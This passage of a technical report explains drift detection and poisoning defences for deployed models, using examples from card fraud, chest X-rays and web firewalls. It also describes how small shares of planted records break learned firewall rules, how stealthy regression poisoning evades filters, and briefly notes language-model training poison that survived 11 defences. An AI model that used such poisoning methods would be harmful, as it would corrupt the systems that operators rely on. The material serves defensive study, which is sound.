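With *n* records in each group, a test at the 1% level gives an alarm when *D* exceeds about 1.63 × √(2/*n*). This threshold is 0.073 for 1,000 records and 0.23 for 100, so a gap of 0.10 would cause an alarm only in the larger sample. At this level, the test gives an alarm 1% of the time when nothing has changed.

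Testing one input at a time misses changes in how inputs occur together, as Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) also point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*. For example, the share of purchases made online and the share made at night could both stay at half while the share made online at night changes.

| | Shop, day | Shop, night | Online, day | Online, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
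| After | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records and can detect this change. It needs a measure of how similar two records are, called a kernel. It then calculates

MMD² = average similarity of two old records + average similarity of two new records − 2 × average similarity of an old and a new record

If the two groups come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero, apart from chance variation. In the example, let the similarity be 1 for two purchases of the same type and 0 otherwise. The averages are 0.25, 0.34 and 0.25, so MMD² is 0.25 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.09.

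To check whether chance could explain this value, the operator mixes the old and new records, divides them at random into two groups and recalculates MMD², repeating this, say, 999 times. If only a few of the random divisions give a value at least as large as the original, the data have probably changed. The test does not show which inputs are responsible.

An operator can also use either test to compare a model's earlier and later outputs. Tracking the share of patients with a sepsis alert, discussed earlier, is a simple version of this. A model usually has far fewer outputs than inputs, so the operator has less to test, and the method ignores input changes that do not affect the outputs.

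### False alarms

An operator who monitors 200 inputs and tests each one daily at the 1% level should expect two false alarms a day. If the inputs are independent, at least one false alarm will occur on 87% of days. Staff would probably soon stop investigating the alarms.

Testing each input at the 0.005% level would limit false alarms to about one day in 100. But with 1,000 records in each group, *D* would have to exceed 0.103 instead of 0.073, so the test would miss some changes it could previously detect.

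With very large samples, tests also detect real changes that hardly ever matter. With a million records in each group, the ordinary 1% test raises an alarm for a gap of only 0.0023. A large card company could get an alarm every day because a quarter of a percent of purchases had moved from one price range to another. Korycki and Krawczyk warn that virtual drift can trigger costly, unnecessary retraining.

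### Changes that only labels can reveal

A frozen model's scores depend entirely on its inputs, so if P(*x*) stays the same, the distribution of the scores does too. When thieves become better at online fraud but the mix of purchases does not change, as in the table of drift types in the first section, no test of the inputs or scores can detect the change, however much data the operator has. Only labels can show that the same purchases have become riskier.

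Detectors that watch errors have the opposite problem. DDM, for example, misses virtual drift that leaves the error rate unchanged. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) states more broadly that DDM cannot detect virtual drift, but DDM may give an alarm if the drift makes the model less accurate.

### Finding leaks despite weekly cycles

Many detectors compare two consecutive windows of data. If a pattern repeats once per window, both windows contain the same mixture of values and the detector finds no difference. This is useful if the pattern is normal, but a weakness if the operator wants to detect it.

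Hinder and colleagues used this property to look for leaks in a drinking-water network by applying a detector based on MMD to pressure measurements. A leak changes the water pressure, but pressure also normally varies between day and night and between weekdays and weekends. The detector flagged weekends when its windows were one day long, but mainly flagged the leak when they were one week long.

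For example, suppose the average pressure is 50 on weekdays and 53 at weekends, when people use less water, and a leak lowers it by 1. Comparing Friday with Saturday gives a difference of 3, three times the effect of the leak. But any seven consecutive days include five weekdays and two weekend days, so their average is 50.9 without a leak and 49.9 once a leak has lasted a full week.

The longer window delays detection because, one day after the leak begins, the latest weekly average has fallen by only a seventh of a unit. A public holiday also breaks the weekly pattern and could cause a false alarm. The operator must know the cycle length in advance. The published test is a demonstration on one network and gives no rates of false alarms or missed leaks.

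### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues tested drift detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada (*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, 2024). A frozen model predicted which of 14 findings, such as pneumonia, each image showed. In spring 2020, COVID-19 brought a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage, and fewer patients came to hospital with other illnesses.

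The researchers compared two ways of detecting the change. The first tracked the model's AUC. The second, which needed no labels, summarised each image's appearance as 512 numbers, added the model's 14 outputs, and used MMD to compare images from two periods. Each comparison used 500 images from each period, and the periods were usually 30 days long and 30 days apart.

The AUC barely changed during the first wave, while the label-free detector signalled its start and end after a delay. Some delay is unavoidable when each comparison needs weeks of images.

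The stable AUC could mean that the change did no harm, but it does not show whether the model's output was still useful for the new patients, because the 14 findings did not include COVID-19. The labels are also uncertain because software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and it may have made more mistakes if the reports changed during the pandemic. The study is good evidence that hospital staff could have noticed the change without labels, but it does not show that they should have stopped using the model.

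Kore and colleagues measured the detectors' sensitivity by adding patients of one type to create artificial changes. With 4,000 images in each group, the combined detector detected the change when 5% of the images came from additional patients aged 18 to 35, but the share had to reach 30% for patients aged 65 or over. The researchers could not explain the difference, and they warn that a detector may protect some groups of patients less well than others.

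Sample size mattered just as much. With 4,000 images, the detector flagged added male patients once they made up 40% of the sample. With 500 images, it missed them at every level tested, up to 50%. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 images. The detector flagged the COVID-19 change with only 500 images per period, so that change was probably much larger than a shift in the balance of men and women.

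When the researchers increased the share of patients from one hospital site, performance measures averaged over all 14 findings changed by less than 3%, but the scores for some individual findings changed more. The individual scores are noisy, however, and tracking each one gives staff more numbers to watch.

Kore and colleagues suggest using a label-free alarm to decide when to pay experts to label new images. Such an alarm can also show that an existing labelled test set no longer represents the patients. In an invented example, 8% of a model's alerts are wrong for men and 20% are wrong for women. If men account for 90% of the alerts in a fixed test set, the overall error rate on that set is 9.2%. If women later account for 90% of the alerts in actual use, the true rate is 18.8%, but the test set still gives 9.2%.

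### Separating harmful changes from harmless ones

A detector can correctly flag a change that does not affect the model's outputs. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed such changes for two frozen chest X-ray models. Each model turns an image into 1,024 internal numbers, and its last layer calculates each output from weighted sums of them. If an output depends only on the sum of two internal numbers, for example, it stays the same when one rises by 1 and the other falls by 1.

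The researchers shifted the model's internal numbers in ways that left every output unchanged. A monitor that applied a form of MMD to a summary of those numbers raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs raised none. The first monitor's alarms were correct, since the numbers had changed, but retraining the model in response would have achieved nothing.

They then altered the X-rays in 30 ways, such as by changing the brightness, blurring them or covering the centre. Across both models, the internal monitor raised an alarm for 97% of the altered sets and the output monitor for 52%. On unaltered images, each monitor raised false alarms in 3% to 7% of tests, close to the intended 5%.

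The output monitor also caught some changes that the internal monitor missed. In a further experiment with two different models, the researchers shifted the outputs by a fixed amount. The output monitor detected all four of the larger shifts, which made the predicted probabilities less accurate, while the internal monitor detected none of them.

The best way to estimate harm without labels depended on how Badea and colleagues measured harm. They first used the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the finding is present, 0 if not). The average change in the predicted probabilities estimated this rise best, with a typical error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for a baseline that always predicted the average harm. But the same signal did worse than the baseline at estimating the loss of AUC.

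This result needs confirmation on natural drift, because software produced all 30 alterations. The two main models also fell short of the minimum AUC of 0.75 that the researchers had required, reaching 0.733 and 0.714. Both models in the further experiment exceeded 0.75, and the internal monitor again raised alarms for changes that left every output the same.

Some newer methods try to raise an alarm only when a model has become less accurate. Badea and colleagues describe one by Amoukou and others. The operator uses labelled records to train a second model that estimates the size of the first model's error on each record. The operator then chooses a cutoff so that most records with estimates above it have large errors. In use, the system needs no labels because it monitors the share of new records with estimates above the cutoff and gives an alarm if that share increases.

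Badea and colleagues tried a simplified version that allowed at most 20% of the selected records to be wrong choices. This version predicted harm poorly, but they do not treat that as evidence against the original method. Their second model explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in the first model's errors, so it provided little useful information.

Even a good second model misses the kind of change described above, because it estimates errors from the inputs and the first model's scores, using a relationship learned from old labels. The alarm is useful when customers start making more purchases of a kind that the fraud model handles badly, because the share above the cutoff rises. But the share doesn't change if the purchases look the same and more of them are fraudulent.

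## Whether monitoring can tell an attack from a real change

Suppose bulk orders of food and household goods normally make up 2% of purchases on a company's cards, and one Monday the share rises to 10%. Customers may be stockpiling, in which case the model should learn that such orders are now normal. But the model should not learn from the orders if a fraud ring is placing them so that its next version will accept bulk purchases on stolen cards. A drift detector can signal the rise, but it can't determine which explanation is right.

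### The argument that it cannot

The case against relying on the detector runs as follows:

1. A real change and a well-made attack can produce the same stream of records.
2. A detector that uses only the stream must treat identical streams alike.
3. The operator should let the model learn from the real change but not from the attack.

The detector is therefore wrong in one of the two cases. Randomizing its decisions does not help. If it reports an attack 30% of the time on this stream, it misclassifies 30% of real changes and 70% of attacks. The two error rates add up to 100% whatever the reporting rate.

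Korycki and Krawczyk argue that existing detectors cannot tell an attack from a real change, because they measure how far new data differ from old without analysing what the new data contain. *Advanced behavioral malware detection* describes one such system. The paper lists "attack-introduced novelty" as a separate type of drift, but the system's three tests only compare distributions. If two of them raise an alarm within ten seconds, the system reports drift, whatever the cause. It retrains on 10,000 recent records when its confidence in the drift is high enough.

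An operator may know that criminals caused a change but not why they did. *BadDomains* describes a system that looks for newly registered phishing sites. Between the system's original evaluation and a trial deployment, Poland's .pl addresses fell from 14.37% to 3.22% of a warning list of such sites. The researchers could not determine the exact reasons. They suggest that other addresses may have been cheaper to use, since the Polish authorities and the .pl registry cooperate closely against cybercrime.

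### What limits an attacker

The argument assumes that an attacker can add enough false records to reproduce a real change. Among 1,000 honest purchases, 20 are bulk orders. To raise the share of bulk orders to 10%, the fraud ring has to add about 89 more, since 109 out of 1,089 is 10%. Keeping this up for 30 days, at 1,000 honest purchases a day, would take about 2,670 false orders, which somebody would have to pay for. If the company has good reason to think that outsiders could place at most 20 false orders per 1,000 honest purchases, those orders could raise the share only to 3.9%, so most of a rise to 10% would have to be real.

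*Adversarially robust change point detection* (2021) treats the problem mathematically. If *F* is the distribution of honest records, *H* is whatever the attacker supplies and ε is the attacker's share, the operator sees the mixture

(1 − ε)*F* + ε*H*

An attacker can use *H* to create a false change or cancel out a real one. The paper looks for methods that still find the changes in the uncontaminated data when ε is below one half, and notes that this may be impossible at one half or above.

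Suppose planted orders make up half the stream. If bulk orders rise from 2% to 10% of honest orders as they fall from 10% to 2% of planted ones, they remain 6% of the whole stream throughout. They also remain 6% if they stay at 2% of honest orders and 10% of planted ones. Nobody could therefore tell from the overall share whether honest customers had changed.

Research on web traffic has found the same threshold. A popular site sometimes gets a sudden rush of genuine visitors, called a flash crowd, and an attacker can imitate one with a network of hijacked computers. *Fool me if you can* finds that statistics cannot reveal the imitation if there are at least as many active hijacked computers as active genuine users. It also finds that attackers can rarely activate that many, and concludes that measures of how the traffic varies can usually expose them.

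The requests in a flash crowd attack look identical in content to genuine ones. *Defending Web Servers Against Flash Crowd Attacks* (Tandon, Palia and colleagues, 2023) therefore models how people interact with a site. An attacker can make each computer behave more like a person, but a computer working at a person's pace sends fewer requests, so the attacker needs more computers.

These limits protect common patterns much better than rare ones. If only one honest purchase in 1,000 includes a certain product, nine planted purchases are enough to make it ten times as common.

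### A drift detector built to resist poisoning

Korycki and Krawczyk designed a detector that relies on such limits. They assume that a real change becomes more visible as the stream goes on, while attacks come and go and usually make up a small part of the data.

Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of recent records. It tries to reconstruct each new record, including its label, from this description. The reconstruction error is the distance between the two:

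*R* = √(Σ(input − reconstructed input)² + Σ(label − reconstructed label)²)

Each class has one label term, with 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. Suppose there are two classes and the network reconstructs the inputs perfectly. If it gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9, *R* is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14. If it gives that label only 0.1, *R* is 1.27.

A single odd record is weak evidence of drift, so the detector averages *R* over batches of 25 to 100 records and fits a line to recent averages to find their trend. It then tests whether the earlier trend helps predict the next one. If it does not, the detector signals drift.

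The detector keeps learning, so poisoned records could teach it to treat false data as normal. Two additions reduce this risk. One reduces how much records with extreme errors affect each update. The other models the noise in every input and switches off inputs that appear corrupted.

### Results against standard detectors

Korycki and Krawczyk compared their detector with five standard ones on 12 data streams, each containing 1 million to 9.6 million records. Six streams were artificial, and six came from sources such as particle physics and network security. Each detector triggered updates to the same kind of adaptive decision tree. In one set of tests, they gave 5% to 25% of the records random wrong labels. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 false concepts, each a coherent group of 250 artificial records.

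They define the relative loss of robustness as

(*M*₀ − *M*ₗ) / *M*₀

where *M*₀ is the tree's accuracy on clean data and *M*ₗ its accuracy at poisoning level *l*. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the loss is 0.25. By this formula, a lower number is better. Yet the paper ranks higher numbers as better, and its own detector has the highest. The formula for averaging over the five poisoning levels also divides by five twice when the levels count equally, which would keep every score at or below 0.2, but the published scores go up to 0.95. They may show the share of accuracy that the tree kept. The table gives simple averages over the 12 streams, with higher scores better.

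| Poisoning | Records with labels | Weakest standard detector | Best standard detector | Robust detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | All | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| False concepts | All | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Wrong labels | 5–30% | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| False concepts | 5–30% | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The robust detector scored best on every stream in all four settings. Without its two additions, it did only about as well as the standard detectors, so its advantage came from reducing the influence of suspect records, not from the neural network. One addition, which shrinks the influence of extreme records, helped more against wrong labels, and the other, a noise model, helped more against false concepts.

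Random wrong labels are closer to noise than to a well-made attack. The false concepts are a better test, but the researchers did not design them to evade this detector. The results therefore show that the detector resists crude poisoning, but not how well it would resist an attacker who knew how it worked.

The damage to the standard detectors is also surprisingly large. A hundred false concepts contain 25,000 records, which is 2.5% of the smallest streams and 0.26% of the largest. According to the paper, trees that relied on standard detectors ended up worse than random guessing. If that holds for accuracy over the whole of the largest stream, each false concept of 250 records must have spoiled most of the roughly 96,000 predictions before the next one. The paper does not explain why the trees failed to recover sooner. Korycki and Krawczyk (2024) published a two-page correction to the journal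 version, which is worth checking before relying on the exact scores.

### The same detector in a lockdown

A lockdown breaks the assumption that real change builds up while suspicious records stay few, because nearly all customers change their habits in the same week. The robust detector would probably still detect the change. It measures how extreme a record is partly against the rest of its batch, so no record stands out if the whole batch has changed. The robust detector also had the best scores on the three artificial streams that contained sudden drift.

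The bulk orders are harder to tell from an attack because only a tenth of purchases have changed. The first stockpilers' records form a small, coherent group that does not fit the established pattern, much like a false concept. If the detector reduces their influence, the model learns about stockpiling late, but if it accepts them, it would also accept a similar group of records from the fraud ring.

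The detector also needs labels. In the tests with few labels, the researchers chose the labeled records at random, and the labels arrived without delay. A card company in the first week of a lockdown would have labels mainly for purchases its own model had flagged as suspicious.

### Drift alarms under poisoning

An operator could look for signs of poisoning in drift alarms if poisoning had a typical effect on them. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang tested for such an effect in *Online AutoML* (2026), using network traffic from Internet-of-Things devices, which are everyday objects with an internet connection. They poisoned the training data of five adaptive classifiers, either by changing labels or by adding random noise of up to 10% of each input's range. They counted alarms from the Early Drift Detection Method, the most sensitive of the three detectors they tried. The first two classifiers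 in the table are single decision trees, and the others combine many trees.

| Classifier | Alarms with 0%, 40% and 100% of labels changed | Alarms with noise in 0%, 40% and 100% of records |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 13, 13, 10 | 13, 0, 13 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 13, 13, 10 | 13, 13, 13 |
| Adaptive random forest | 13, 3, 10 | 13, 0, 4 |
| Leveraging bagging | 0, 15, 10 | 0, 24, 0 |
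| Streaming random patches | 2, 5, 7 | 13, 1, 0 |

The number of alarms is not a reliable sign of poisoning. Four of the five classifiers produced 13 alarms in at least one run without poisoning, and heavy poisoning sometimes produced none. For streaming random patches, two runs without poisoning produced 2 and 13 alarms, so chance alone can change the count considerably.

A simpler explanation than poisoning for the repeated 13s is that the classifier gave every record the more common label. The published accuracy of 94.2% and the other scores from those runs match, or almost match, what such a classifier would get. It is wrong whenever the rarer kind of traffic appears, so the alarms reflect the order of the records. The repeated 10s fit a classifier that always gives the rarer label.

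Nwokoye and colleagues also checked whether alarms coincided with poisoned records. In the run with 24 alarms, one did, and in the tests with changed labels none did. These results are weak evidence, because no alarms coincided with poisoned records even when the researchers had changed every training label, presumably because the detector was watching predictions on other records. The study used one dataset, without repeated runs or significance tests, and the researchers warn against treating a drift alarm as proof of poisoning.

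An alarm can help an attacker if it automatically starts retraining. *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector* reports a laboratory demonstration in which researchers staged a disturbance near a sensor. The drift alarm went off as designed, and the device then learned the disturbed readings as a second normal state.

The absence of an alarm does not prove that a model is safe, since Hinder and colleagues show that commonly used detectors miss some patterns of drift. In a 2026 study, Yang and colleagues found that malware classifiers and their drift detectors respond differently to the same attack.

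### Evidence from outside the stream

The argument from identical streams applies only to a detector that has nothing else to go on. An operator can also use other information, and Bayes' rule gives its effect:

odds of an attack afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if attack) / P(evidence if real change)

If the data stream is equally likely under both explanations, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Useful evidence is much more likely under one explanation than the other.

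The source of each record can help distinguish an attack from a real change. Stockpilers should mostly be established customers with different addresses and devices, while a fraud ring is more likely to use new accounts or a few delivery addresses. Suppose the company starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the bulk orders are an attack, then finds that most come from accounts less than a week old. If the chance of this is 60% in an attack and 5% in stockpiling, the odds of an attack rise to 3 to 1. The evidence is weaker if attackers can buy old accounts, or if a lockdown leads many honest people to open their first account.

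**Independently obtained labels.** The company can ask cardholders about 50 randomly chosen bulk orders, using contact details from before the surge. If 10% of the orders used stolen cards, the sample has a 99.5% chance of including at least one fraudulent order. Waiting for disputes is less reliable, because nobody disputes an order that the fraud ring paid for with its own cards. A phone call would not expose such an order either, so investigators would also have to check who the buyers are.

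Data from unrelated sources can help distinguish an attack from a real change. If people are stockpiling, supermarket shelves empty and wholesalers ship more. A fraud ring that can flood one company with orders usually can't produce these effects. If the effects have a 90% chance of appearing under stockpiling and a 10% chance under an attack, seeing them lowers the odds of an attack from 3:1 to 1:3. The sources have to be separate, because two reports that both draw on the company's own payments would agree whether or not the stockpiling was real.

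Knowledge of real events can help tell an attack from a real change. If a lockdown was announced the evening before, a surge in purchases is much more likely to be stockpiling. The details should also fit the event. A lockdown explains a run on flour and toilet paper across the country, but not a run on gift cards in one town.

Sethi and Kantardzic describe another sign that applies when attackers try to evade a model. These attackers change only the malicious records, and only in ways that get past the model in use. Ordinary changes in habits should also affect legitimate purchases, and some of those changes are unrelated to the model's weaknesses. The operator needs reliable labels to see this difference. If malicious records come to match legitimate ones exactly, retraining on the same inputs cannot separate them, and the operator has to collect new kinds of information about each record.

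### Attacks during a crisis

In the example, the new accounts suggest an attack and the empty shelves suggest stockpiling. Both may be happening, because an attacker can act during a real change. Supermarket stocks and news reports help explain the surge as a whole, but they do not show that every order is honest.

A crisis also makes planted orders harder to notice. On an ordinary day, adding 89 planted orders to 1,000 honest purchases raises the number of bulk orders from 20 to 109. If stockpiling has already raised the number of honest bulk orders to 100, the same 89 raise the total to 189, or 17% of all purchases. The company has no earlier lockdown to compare with, so it cannot tell whether 17% is too high.

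A company has good reasons to make its model accept new patterns more readily. It may shorten the training window, as Instacart did in 2020, or set its fraud model to allow more unusual purchases.

Checks on individual orders still work under these conditions. Of the 189 bulk orders, 47% are planted, so a random sample of 20 would contain nine or ten planted orders on average. The company would learn more from spending a few hours checking the buyers behind those 20 orders than from a longer record of the surge.

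## Screening new data and controlling updates

While investigators check the bulk orders, more purchases arrive, and the card company has to decide which of them its model may learn from. The company can intervene at several points between receiving a batch and releasing a retrained model. Nearly every control that limits poisoning also slows the model's response to a real change.

### One batch from arrival to release

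Suppose the company receives labels for 10,000 purchases one Monday. The delays in this table are invented but plausible.

| Step | What the company does | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Record the source | Stores the account, device, merchant and origin of the label with each purchase | None |
| Hold the batch | Keeps it out of the training data | 7 days |
| Cap influence | Limits how many records one account can contribute | Habits confined to a few accounts take longer to learn |
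| Filter | Removes records that look false | Hours, but a new habit may have to appear in several batches |
| Retrain a copy | Leaves the current model in use meanwhile | Hours |
| Acceptance test | Compares the copy with the current model on trusted data | 1 day, or more if it needs new labels |
| Small release | Lets the copy score 1% of purchases | 3 days |
| Watch and restore | Returns to the old version if the copy does worse | None, unless the company has to start again |

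The batch affects most customers about 11 days after its labels arrive. If those labels took 30 days to arrive, the model responds to a change about six weeks after the change began.

Recording the source adds no delay, and without it the company cannot cap an account's influence or find the other records from an account that turns out to be false. Holding the batch gives investigators time to check a random sample, and a few late complaints may correct wrong labels. But during the first week of a lockdown, the model learns nothing about it. The company could instead hold only records from new accounts. Most stockpilers' purchases would then reach the model at once, but so would those of attackers who have bought old accounts.

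A cap on records per source works only if the false records are concentrated in a few sources. If a fraud ring places 89 orders through five accounts, a limit of three per account leaves 15. If it places one order through each of 89 accounts, the limit removes nothing.

### Firewall rules learned from live traffic

Web application firewalls inspect the requests that people send to a website, and most look for signs of known attacks. *WAPP* (2026), a study from the Cairo company Cyshield and Coventry University's branch in Egypt, describes a system that instead learns what people normally enter in each field, such as a username or a page number, and blocks everything else. If attackers are active while it learns, it may learn to allow their attacks.

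The researchers first trained the unprotected system on 990 honest entries from the username field of a practice website, adding different shares of planted attacks. They then tested the resulting rules against ten attacks.

| Planted share of training entries | Approximate number planted | Attacks admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | None |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% (average of three runs) |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% (average of three runs) |
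| 1% to 10% | 10 to 110 | All |

The study classifies the rules as "Degraded" at 0.2% and "Broken" at 0.5%. So few entries were enough, probably because the unprotected system permits any character it has seen, however rarely. The rules still admitted all 15 honest usernames in the test, so user complaints would not have revealed the damage. Even without poisoning, a free-text comment field admitted three of the ten attacks, because honest comments contain much of the same punctuation.

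The protected version applies up to seven checks, which the study calls trust signals:

- It drops requests that the existing firewall has flagged, and ignores an address after three flags.
- It learns only from requests that the website processed successfully.
- It requires activity to extend over at least 12 hours.
- It writes a rule only after seeing at least 50 different addresses.
- It also requires at least 50 requests.
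- It permits a special character only if at least 90% of entries contain it.
- It can limit each address to 30 requests, though this check is off by default.

None of the checks requires a clean dataset to start from. The researchers tested them on 1,080 honest and 116 planted records, then measured how the rules handled 66 attacks. The last column combines the first two into a score, where 100% is best.

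| Protection | Rules that admit an attack | Attacks admitted | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 35% | 53% |
| An older method of profiling requests | 55% | 29% | 62% |
| 90% requirement alone | 27% | 24% | 74% |
| All seven checks | 11% | 9% | 90% |

The score is one minus the harmonic mean of the two failure rates. With all seven checks, the rules blocked 2.2% of honest requests in this test, which included no free text.

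The checks that remove records missed 40 of the 116 planted ones. The 90% requirement limited the damage because the missed records could not make a rare character acceptable. Dropping this requirement lowered the score to 77%, while dropping any other single check did not lower it. The cap on each address did not help at the amount of poisoning tested, but caps may still help against an attacker with only a few addresses.

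If no honest entry contains a quotation mark, an attacker's entries with quotation marks have to outnumber the honest entries nine to one for the character to appear in 90% of all entries. The researchers also simulated an attacker who used 60 addresses for more than 12 hours to get past the other checks. The target character never appeared in more than half of the entries, and no attack succeeded in 20 tests.

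This protection made the system unusable for some fields. With the default checks, it admitted no attacks at poisoning levels up to 10%, but it blocked 12 of 15 honest usernames and all 15 honest comments, far above the study's 5% limit for such errors. On another set of 43 usernames, the 90% requirement blocked 28. A 10% requirement blocked none, and the rules still stopped all 13 real attacks. But an attacker would then need only one planted entry for every nine honest ones, and the study's poisoning tests cover only requirements between 70% and 95%.

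A high requirement also prevents adaptation. If a website starts to accept hyphenated usernames, the hyphen stays blocked unless nearly everyone uses one, so somebody has to permit it by hand. The researchers used simulated traffic on test websites and did not follow the rules through later changes. They list better handling of drift as future work.

### Removing records that do not fit

Models that predict a number, such as electricity demand, need a different kind of filter. One well-known method, TRIM, fits the model, keeps a set number of records with the smallest errors, and repeats. It removes planted records that lie far from the honest ones. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) shows that TRIM can fail when an attacker plants more records but keeps each one close to the honest data. The planted records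 pull the model towards themselves, so their errors shrink while those of honest records grow. TRIM may then discard honest records and keep planted ones.

The researchers tested several defences on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, with up to 45% of records planted. Against the stealthiest attacks, most defences produced larger errors than no defence. This is partly because the researchers set the filters that need a rejection rate to remove 40% of records, whatever share was planted. If only 10% are planted, such a filter must discard at least a third of the honest records. However, an operator would face a similar problem because they would not know the true share.

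Their own filter, BayesClean, does not need this number. It fits a linear model that gives each prediction a variance:

σ² = estimated noise in the data + uncertainty about the model's parameters

BayesClean accepts records within 0.5σ of the prediction, flags those between 0.5σ and 1.5σ for inspection, and rejects the rest. When planted records contradict legitimate ones, the estimated noise rises and the accepted band widens, so the filter does not have to remove a fixed number of records. In the experiments, the researchers also rejected the flagged records, which is strict because only about 38% of normally distributed data falls within 0.5σ of the mean.

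In an artificial example, TRIM began to fail when about 24% of records were planted, even though the researchers had set it to the exact number of planted records. BayesClean still worked at 30%. On the real datasets, BayesClean's advantage appeared mainly above 20% to 30%, and at lower shares it was about as good as the other methods. An attacker might reach such shares by taking over many sensors of the same make, but would find it harder on a busy payment network. BayesClean protected neural networks less effectively and sometimes increased their errors.

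A rival method, DUTI, looks for training records that conflict with a small trusted set. It also did well, except on house prices, where it had only eight trusted records. This suggests that even a small trusted set can be useful, though eight records may be too few.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues deliberately removed drift by dividing the records at random instead of by date, so their results do not show whether BayesClean can keep legitimate records after a shock. A filter that compared data from the first days of the French lockdown with data from years of ordinary days would probably have removed many of the records the electricity model most needed.

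Filtering has limits for language models too. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe poisoned training data that survived all 11 data-level defences they tested.

### Guarantees for models that update online

If filters miss some planted records, an operator may want to know the most damage those records could do. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate such a limit for models that update after every record. Their attacker sees the model's whole history and chooses each planted record accordingly. The guarantee covers the model's average loss over a long period and rests on three assumptions:

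- Each record has the same fixed probability of being planted.
- Every planted record lies within a known range.
- The distribution of honest records never changes.

Let θ be the model's current parameters, θ′ its parameters after the next update, and *z* the planted record. For any function λ of the parameters,

average loss ≤ largest value, over all θ and *z*, of [loss(θ) + expected λ(θ′) − λ(θ)]

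Over many updates, the rises and falls in the value of the function λ nearly cancel, so they hardly affect the average. If the loss plus the expected change in λ stays within some limit at every step, the long-run average loss cannot exceed that limit either. The researchers search for the λ that gives the lowest limit.

An invented example shows how tight the limit can be. A running average moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new value. Honest values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, and an attacker supplies 5% of the values, all between −10 and 10. The table gives the average squared error, with λ proportional to the squared estimate.

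| Fraction moved per update | No attack | Attacker always sends 10 | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 1.24 |

A cleverer attack might do more damage than always sending 10, so the true worst case lies between the last two columns. The limit is at most 17% too high for the slower average and 31% too high for the faster one. Updating ten times as fast more than triples the limit. But the slower average looks better partly because the honest values do not drift, and the guarantee would not apply if they did.

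Bose and colleagues tested their method on estimates of averages, image classifiers and a simple model that scores the helpfulness of chatbot replies. In the image tests, attackers supplied 1% to 5% of the records, and every attack they tried did less damage than the limit allowed. The researchers graph the gap but don't state its size. They worked out guarantees for averages and linear classifiers, and left deep neural networks to future work.

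### Why an acceptance test can block a correct update

After retraining a copy of the model, the company compares it with the current model on trusted data, meaning labelled records that outsiders could not have influenced. If those records are all old, the test may reject an update that has correctly adapted to recent changes.

Suppose 60% of bulk orders were fraudulent before a lockdown, but only 5% are fraudulent once people start stockpiling. The current model flags every bulk order, while the updated model accepts them all. The two models treat other purchases alike.

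| 1,000 test purchases from | Bulk orders | Fraudulent bulk orders | Errors by current model | Errors by updated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lockdown | 20 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| First week of lockdown | 100 | 5 | 95 | 5 |

The current model scores better on the old test data, although it now makes 19 times as many mistakes on bulk orders. The company needs a fresh random sample with labels that do not depend on the model's score or on customers' complaints. If investigators check 50 recent bulk orders, they should find about 30 frauds at the old rate and two or three at the new one, which is enough to recognise the change. Distinguishing a 5% fraud rate from an 8% one would take roughly 500 orders and delay the update much longer.

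Old trusted data are still useful for testing abilities that should not have changed, such as recognising a stolen card used in two countries within an hour. The company can require the updated model to keep those abilities and use the fresh sample to test how it handles bulk orders. It can also give a missed fraud more weight than a false alarm.

The WAPP study found a similar problem with unrepresentative test data. In an artificial test set, rules with high scores for supporting evidence blocked no legitimate entries. But one username rule with a high score blocked most of the 43 more realistic usernames mentioned above.

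A poisoned update can still pass the test. Like the spam-filter defence described earlier, the test uses known cases, so it cannot reveal an error that affects only cases outside that set. Slow poisoning can also pass if the company compares each version only with the previous night's. If the test tolerates a rise of one percentage point in missed fraud, an attacker can cause a rise of half a point each night and every update will pass, but the total rise after 30 nights will be 15 points. Also comparing each update with a version from a month earlier would reveal the trend.

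### Small releases and restoring an old version

Releasing the updated copy to 1% of purchases limits the harm if the tests missed something. Suppose the company handles 100,000 purchases a day, of which 0.3% are fraudulent. The copy then scores 1,000 purchases a day, including about three frauds. If it flags 3% of purchases instead of 1%, the company will see about 30 alerts instead of ten on the first day. But three frauds a day are far too few for the company to detect that the copy misses half of all frauds instead of a third, and their labels may arrive weeks later.

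The company can learn more by running the copy in shadow mode, where it scores every purchase but its scores have no effect. This quickly reveals a surge in alerts, but it does not shorten the label delay.

If the copy does badly, the company can quickly restore the old version, but the poisoned records may still be in storage, and the next retraining would bring the damage back. With a 90-day training window, those records could affect new versions for up to three months. The company therefore has to remove them too, which is much easier if it recorded their sources. It should also keep several older versions, because slow poisoning may have affected the most recent ones.

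### Pausing, simpler models and human correction

When the company trusts neither the new data nor the old model, it can stop updates and keep scoring purchases with the current version. This keeps out new poisoned data but also stops the model from adapting. Stopping the model's output, as Michigan did with its sepsis alerts, also prevents harmful false alarms, but staff lose the correct alerts as well.

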